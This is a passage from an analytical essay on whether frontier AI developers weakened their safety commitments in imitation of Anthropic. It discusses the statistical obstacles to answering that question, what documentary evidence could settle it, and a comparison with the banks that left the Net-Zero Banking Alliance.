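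Lei and Sudijono propose leaving out two units at a time, which gives much finer p-values. With five firms, however, their test would only be guaranteed to keep the false alarm rate to at most one in five. In their simulations, which used 30 states, the rate was lower than the guaranteed limit.

### Firms that react to each other at once

Rivals watch each other as well as the company that withdrew. If OpenAI and Google both shorten their tests in the same month, each may be reacting to the other, or both may be reacting to a demanding customer. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called this the *reflection problem*, because someone who sees a figure and its mirror image move together can't tell from the movement alone which one is causing it.

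A little arithmetic shows how serious this is. Suppose that two similar firms each cut their testing by an amount that depends on a shared pressure and on the other firm's cut:

own cut = shared pressure + *b* × the other firm's cut

Here *b* measures how strongly each firm follows the other. Suppose that both cut their tests by 10 days.

| Strength of imitation, *b* | Shared pressure needed to explain the cuts | Each firm's cut | One firm's cut if the other restored its tests |
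|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 0.5 | 5 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| 0.8 | 2 days | 10 days | 2 days |

An observer sees 10 days in every case. But persuading one firm to restore its tests would have no effect on the other firm in the first case, and would reverse most of the other firm's cut in the last.

More data of the same kind wouldn't show whether developers are responding to a rival or to pressures they share. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) starts from the observation that members of a group tend to behave alike. Manski found that researchers can't infer whether the group influences its members unless they already know whom each person or firm compares itself with. Even then, whether they can infer it depends on how the things that define the group are related to the things that directly affect behaviour. For frontier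 developers, these are nearly the same things. Developers compare themselves with one another because they build similar models for similar customers under the same laws, and those are also the shared pressures that a researcher wants to rule out.

An encyclopedia entry, *Reflection Problem*, lists several ways to identify a group's influence on its members. One is to know how long that influence takes. If a full rewrite of a safety framework takes at least three months, a rewrite published in March can't be a response to Anthropic, but a shorter test in June might be. However, nobody outside the companies knows the delay, and it could be as short as an afternoon if the only change is a deleted sentence.

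Another approach is to find an *instrument*, something that influenced Anthropic's decision but could have affected its rivals only through that decision. The Pentagon's ultimatum doesn't qualify because it also reached the rivals directly. Neither does the approach of powerful models, which every developer could see coming. A scheduling accident at Anthropic would be a better candidate, such as a board meeting that shifted the announcement by two months for reasons unrelated to AI. If rivals' changes then shifted by two months as well, imitation would be the natural explanation. No such accident is publicly known.

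### What documents could prove

Because the statistics are so weak, a single dated draft could be better evidence than all of them. Meta is the obvious example because it published a new framework, with a softer rule on halting development, six weeks after the withdrawal. If a draft from January already contained the phrase about keeping risks "within acceptable levels", Meta was not imitating the withdrawal. The case for imitation would be strong if the January draft still promised to halt development and somebody deleted that promise in March with a note about Anthropic.

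Testing schedules would help in the same way. A manager who cut a test from six weeks to four probably explained why in a message to the people running it. If the message cites Anthropic, that may only be an excuse, but the message would at least show when the company decided and what alternatives it considered.

The easiest evidence to find would be a company invoking its competitor clause, because OpenAI would have to announce that it had done so and Anthropic would have to discuss it in a Risk Report. Either statement would connect the company's choice to a competitor's conduct, though not necessarily to the events of February. The absence of such a statement proves little, since both companies can take competitors into account less formally.

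Published frameworks are available to everyone, but they are the weakest documentary evidence. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies may not do what their frameworks describe, and that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. The Future of Life Institute goes further and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Still, Stelling and colleagues' scores, which range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, are a useful baseline. Someone could apply the same 65 criteria to the 2026 texts to see where the promises had weakened, which would be fairer than arguing over selected sentences.

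Internal records usually become public through lawsuits, regulators or whistleblowers. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could be another source, if they can see old drafts and schedules as well as models.

### What a fitted model can and can't recover

A researcher can also use a strategic model to estimate a rival's reaction without looking for it in the data. The researcher observes how fast the labs are moving, works out what incentives would produce that speed, and calculates how the other labs would react if one changed its behavior.

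Gan's model of three racing labs shows where this goes wrong. The labs' speed fixes only the product of κ, the contest's sensitivity to a lead, and π, the prize's share of everything at stake:

κπ = (V − Nr) ÷ (N − 1)

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is (8.25% − 0.75%) ÷ 2, or 0.0375. Any κ and π with that product satisfy the condition, but different pairs can imply opposite reactions when one of three evenly matched labs speeds up slightly.

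| κ | π | Product | A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds by | Prize, as a multiple of each lab's stake | Rivals' reaction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.150 | 0.25 | 0.0375 | 6.0 | 1 | Slow down |
| 0.075 | 0.50 | 0.0375 | 2.5 | 3 | None |
| 0.050 | 0.75 | 0.0375 | 1.8 | 9 | Speed up |

So a model that fits the labs' speed perfectly may still predict the wrong direction of response. A second kind of evidence could distinguish between the rows. If records from earlier technology races showed that a one-year lead typically doubled a company's odds of leading the market, κ would be about 0.058, the prize would have to be large, and rivals would speed up after a withdrawal. But search engines and smartphones may not be a good guide to advanced AI.

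Even the speed is an assumption in Gan's model, and no lab publishes the share of compute it gives to capability research.

### The banks that left a climate alliance

Banking has seen a similar sequence of promises and retreats, with far more firms and far better records. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021, promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set nearer-term targets for particular sectors within 18 months of joining. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to TerraDaily.

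Goldman Sachs was the first to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, according to e-mc2.gr's *The world's biggest climate finance coalition is in crisis*. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase soon followed. BankTrack's *The NZBA's moment of truth* counted eleven departures by early 2025. Canadian and Japanese lenders also left, and Trellis reports that HSBC, Barclays and UBS did too. The alliance suspended its activities in late August 2025 and closed on 3 October, as reported in Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025).

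The American banks shared a cause for leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, although their exits look like imitation because one bank left and the rest followed. ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks' climate ambitions?* attributes the exits mainly to the change in US climate policy. Some American lawmakers had also alleged that membership broke antitrust law, according to *Net-Zero Banking Alliance folds after mass exodus by members*, and state attorneys-general had opened an investigation in 2022.

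Share prices give some independent evidence. An *event study* estimates how a share would have moved with the rest of the market on a given day and attributes any remaining movement to the news. Hartanto and colleagues did this for 102 listed banks. On average, leaving had no meaningful effect on a bank's share price, but on several exit dates the shares of banks that stayed in the alliance fell. That fits a form of imitation in which each departure makes staying less attractive for the others. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, also found no significant reaction to exits, although founding members' shares had lost about 2% when they joined. The method would be of little use for 24 February 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares and any movement in Google's or Meta's could have been a reaction to the Pentagon.

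All six large American banks left the alliance, but by March 2025 only Wells Fargo had also abandoned its own climate targets, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. A researcher who treated every exit as a dropped target would have counted six retreats instead of one.

Lending is a better measure of conduct than either. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, in *Business as usual*, used official records of bank lending from 19 European countries. Banks that joined cut their lending to the sectors they had targeted by about 20%, so joining would have looked successful in a simple before-and-after comparison. The apparent effect disappeared when the researchers compared members with non-members, and targeted sectors with other sectors. They could rule out, with 95% confidence, a cut of more than 2.6% in members' lending to firms in targeted sectors relative to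 other banks. Firms that borrowed from members were no more likely to set climate targets of their own. Joining did improve a bank's environmental and social rating, by 0.6 points out of 10.

A later version, *Business as Usual*, adds that members did not increase their financing of renewable energy and that their borrowers did not reduce verified emissions.

The promise could still have worked without the comparison showing a difference, if the alliance persuaded non-members to cut lending too. That seems unlikely, because the more probable spillover was polluting firms moving their borrowing from members to other banks. That switching would have made members appear to cut lending more than other banks, but the comparison showed no such difference.

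Other studies disagree about whether pledges matter. Sastry and colleagues cite two in which banks with climate targets did reduce lending to large polluters, and the borrowers couldn't easily replace the money. Those studies covered syndicated loans, which several banks make together and which make up only around 15% of the lending in the European records. A third study found full displacement, which is rarely measured. When the US Department of Justice pressed banks to stop lending to industries with a high risk of fraud and money laundering, the targeted banks complied, and the borrowers replaced all of the credit elsewhere.

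By October 2025, TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) concluded that banks had made "little progress or weakened action on climate change". If joining the alliance had hardly changed lending, leaving it would also have changed little, and the series of exits was a poor guide to what happened to emissions. The same could be true of pause commitments, though the parallel is imperfect because bank targets applied to loans the banks were making every day, while Anthropic had not yet had to pause because of any model.

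The banking study was possible because companies had to report loans to a register in a standard form, but AI has no equivalent. Researchers would learn more about imitation from a register that recorded the start and end dates of each dangerous-capability test, the model's internal release date and the safeguards in place than from another round of policy documents. Four or five companies would still be too few for a significance test, but researchers could see what each company had done.

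### What each view predicts

Weaker published promises are the least useful sign because they are consistent with all three views. Even someone who thinks rivals take the same risks either way expects them to delete promises they never meant to keep. Testing times, the safeguards on new models and dated internal records would help distinguish between the views much better, but outsiders can't see them.

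| Measure | Rivals take the same risks either way | Rivals weaken their own commitments | Rivals respond to what replaces the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published pause commitments | Change on each company's own schedule, if at all | Weaken after 24 February, soonest where they most resembled Anthropic's | Weaken where new terms allow it, and hold where a competitor offers to match |
| New wording | Follows the statutes | Borrows from version 3.0, perhaps without its Risk Reports | Adds conditions about competitors, and may add Risk Reports |
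| Testing times and safeguards | Continue their earlier trend | Become shorter and weaker from the next release | Move towards the competitor that a company's own clause takes as its standard |
| Gaps between releases | Depend on existing plans and government orders | Shrink, most of all at Anthropic's closest competitors | Change once there is clear evidence about a competitor's models |
| More and less exposed firms | Behave alike, apart from older differences | The more exposed weaken further | Differ according to their clauses |
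| Internal records | Show decisions that predate the withdrawal or ignore it | Show drafts that changed after it and because of it | Show assessments of competitors' safeguards, or an invoked clause |
| Another developer's pause | Rivals carry on, and may gain customers, staff or investment | Rivals also hold back, if imitation works in both directions | Rivals hold back if the terms are shared and they can check compliance |
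| Response ratio | About zero, or negative if risk is displaced | Positive | Positive, zero or negative, depending on the terms |
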